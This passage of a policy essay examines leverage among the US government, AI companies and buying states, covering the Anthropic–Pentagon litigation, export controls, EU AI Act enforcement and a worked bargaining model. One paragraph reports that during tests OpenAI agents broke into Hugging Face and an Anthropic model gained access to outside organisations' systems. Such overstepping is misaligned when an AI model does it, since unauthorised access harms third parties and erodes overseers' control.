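Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that it could not. Once Claude is running on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officials type. Anthropic could withhold newer versions, and the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, but the department had chosen to make that switch.

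The case supports the earlier point that customers have some protection if they run their copy of a model on systems the maker cannot reach, even if the model is closed. Chuck Flint, who runs an advocacy group, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026) that even the US government lacks this sort of control and that taxpayers are "funding someone else's leverage". He promotes one company, Cohere, as the answer. He is right that Anthropic and the Pentagon should have settled the terms before signing, but the Pentagon had more control over its copies of Claude than he suggests.

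### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had not given it a fair process beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

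Lin reasoned in part that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. On 2 March Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, but two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The government had also retreated from Hegseth's original announcement. Its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

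The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

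Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

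The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but the California ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

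So far, Anthropic has kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. A company with good lawyers and many other customers can evidently refuse its home government's contract terms. But when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export order in June, backed by criminal penalties, the company complied within hours. A buying state might hope that its provider would resist informal pressure from Washington on its behalf, but it should expect the provider to obey a formal order.

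### What Washington has gained

Ten days before that export order, the White House published an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites companies to let the US government examine certain advanced models before any other "trusted partner" gets them. Officials use a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where the European Commission's AI Office can demand information and test models under published law.

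The American arrangement is voluntary, and there is a good case for it. Officials who see a model early can look for dangerous abilities and protect government systems before attackers get the model. Companies have a reason to accept because early cooperation may help them win government contracts. But RUSI points out that such access has no common standard, so each company has to negotiate alone, and a company that officials have just called a supply-chain risk is badly placed to refuse.

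The US government might gain another way to influence AI companies' decisions by investing in them. According to RUSI, Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in these companies, as the government did when it acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel. As a shareholder, the government would profit from a company's foreign sales, which might make it slower to interrupt them.

In December 2026 the US government learned before its allies did that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before announcing them in a joint statement on 5 December. They did not name the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most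 sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

Britain's cyber-security agency learned of the weaknesses from the United States, according to The Record, a cyber-security news site. The agency confirmed that the weaknesses were real and affected algorithms now in use. American companies had good reason to go to their own government first, and every extra person who knew the details increased the risk of a leak. Nothing suggests that the US government delayed telling Britain. But Britain depended on its willingness to share the information, despite having agreements with both companies that included work on AI security or safe AI development.

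The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, works by increasing foreign reliance on American technology. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects through diplomacy and help with financing. A buyer such as Chile may get a complete system on better terms than it could negotiate alone. But if it buys the whole package, it depends on firms under American jurisdiction for everything from repairs to new models.

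The programme also gives the United States more to lose from a cut-off, since each sale creates income that an export ban would end. It is unclear how far the programme will spread American AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held five days after the June suspension, reports doubts that the government can run such a strategy. It describes the federal lenders meant to support exports as hard to use effectively. The quality of American products attracts buyers anyway, but unpredictable policy may put them off.

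### What buying states can threaten

A buying state needs something that the companies or Washington would miss. The Stanford memo suggests scarce resources such as critical minerals or cheap energy, a market too large for companies to ignore, and valuable local data. It gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples of what the US might want. It is less clear what a country without such assets could offer.

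The memo also warns that a country may be able to use this leverage only once, because providers will then find other sources. Suppose a host state supplies power to a data centre that earns a company £600 million a year, and the company would need two years to replace it. A threat to cut the power could be worth up to £1.2 billion to the state. But if the state cut the power, the company would build its next data centre in another country, and the state would lose both its income from the data centre and its leverage. The threat is more useful as a deterrent, provided the company believes the state would act on it.

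The reported rush for backup contracts after the June suspension suggests that American leverage can weaken in the same way. A buying state with a modest market could speed this up by giving alternative suppliers some business before it needs them.

Cheap energy is also less of an advantage when the United States controls the chips. Brazil could bargain with a company that wanted to build data centres there, but under the November chip rule the company might need the US government's permission to fulfil the deal.

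The memo describes a bargain in which the US government would guarantee another country access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. Workshop participants doubted that buyers would trust such a guarantee. They also discussed a coalition that would pool its purchasing power to support an alternative to American and Chinese technology. Its members would have to agree on common standards, and the US government might offer some of them separate deals to break it up.

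### Regulating a supplier

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license the creative work they train on, objected that Britain cannot properly regulate these companies while building them into its own workings. DSIT replied that its use of AI "in no way limits our ability to regulate it", according to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025). The department compared AI to medicines, which the National Health Service buys and the state also regulates.

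The comparison shows that a state can buy from an industry and regulate it strictly. But in Britain a separate agency licenses medicines, whereas DSIT both signs memoranda with AI companies and leads on AI policy. Newton-Rex was mainly concerned about copyright. Ministers had just defeated demands in the House of Lords for more copyright protection for artists. They might have taken the same position even if no official had used ChatGPT, because they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

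The EU is a better test. European governments and businesses rely heavily on American AI, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the companies that make it. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in a separate incident an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations' systems.

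OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report. "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules," said Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology.

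The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission may not have a strong case, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies for this reason. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

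These steps show that a state can regulate a supplier it depends on. They do not yet show that it can do so successfully, because the Commission has not fined either company or formally opened a case. If the Commission dropped the matter now, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had given in to pressure or followed good legal advice.

A government with a large market can put much more pressure on a company through regulation than by cancelling a contract. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. For the invented company with revenue of £50 billion, the maximum fine would be £1.5 billion, or 30 times what it would lose if the state ended its deal. If the company earned £10 billion a year in Europe, that fine would equal about eight weeks of its European revenue, so it would have a strong reason to pay rather than leave the market.

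A small country could not make the same threat work. If the company earned only £300 million a year there, the fine would equal five years of local revenue, and the company might prefer to leave. Britain is between these cases. It could pass a law with fines as large as the EU's, but ministers would have to judge whether a company would pay or withdraw a model that government departments used.

A company might also stay but release new models later in Europe, or share less with European regulators than with other governments. RUSI reports that the leading AI companies are already reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Act lets the office demand access, but officials may learn less from a company that provides only what the law requires.

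### Power used and power in reserve

People often argue about this subject as though anything a party could do were something it had done. The table separates the two.

| Party | Already done | Possible, with no public evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Halted foreign access to two models; excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work | Threatening to cut off an ally unless it changes a policy |
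| AI companies | Chose who got the most advanced models first; refused the Pentagon's terms | Withdrawing a service to win a political concession from a buying state |
| Buying states | Demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic under EU law | Fining either company under the AI Act; shutting off a data centre's power |

On this evidence, the US government has gained the most power over buying states, because it alone has stopped allied governments from using a model already on sale. It has also gained some power over the companies, though Lin's ruling limits how it can punish a company that disagrees with it. The companies decide much of what buying states can use from day to day, but they have to compete for customers and comply with American orders. The EU has real power over the companies and has begun to use it, but most buying states cannot do the same alone.

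Power can also affect decisions without anyone making a threat. A British minister might abandon a tax on technology companies because she was worried about losing access to their models, even if neither the companies nor Washington had said anything. The lack of public threats is therefore rather weak evidence that dependence has had no influence. Still, dependence may not explain every decision that suits an American company, since ministers may simply want the investment.

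### If the gap widens

Who gains power depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The Stanford memo describes two possible futures. In one, open models remain good enough for most purposes, so buying states can choose from more suppliers and have less at stake in the race to build the most advanced models. In the other, a few American companies pull far ahead, giving the United States "unprecedented insight and international leverage".

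With today's fallback, the invented state would lose £60 million a year if its deal ended, and by the bargaining formula it would concede £5 million. If a much better frontier model raised the value of the deal from £200 million to £400 million, while the fallback still preserved only £140 million, the state would lose £260 million and concede £105 million. It would be more dependent even though its fallback was as good as before. If instead open models improved enough to preserve £190 million of the original £200 million, the company would concede £20 million to the state.

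Who would benefit from a wider gap depends on how many companies are ahead. If several American companies had equally good models, competition would limit what any of them could charge, but the US government could still block them all. If one company were far ahead, it would have more power over its customers and probably over Washington. The fears of extreme concentration discussed earlier would also become more realistic. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government might try to compel such a company rather than bargain with it.
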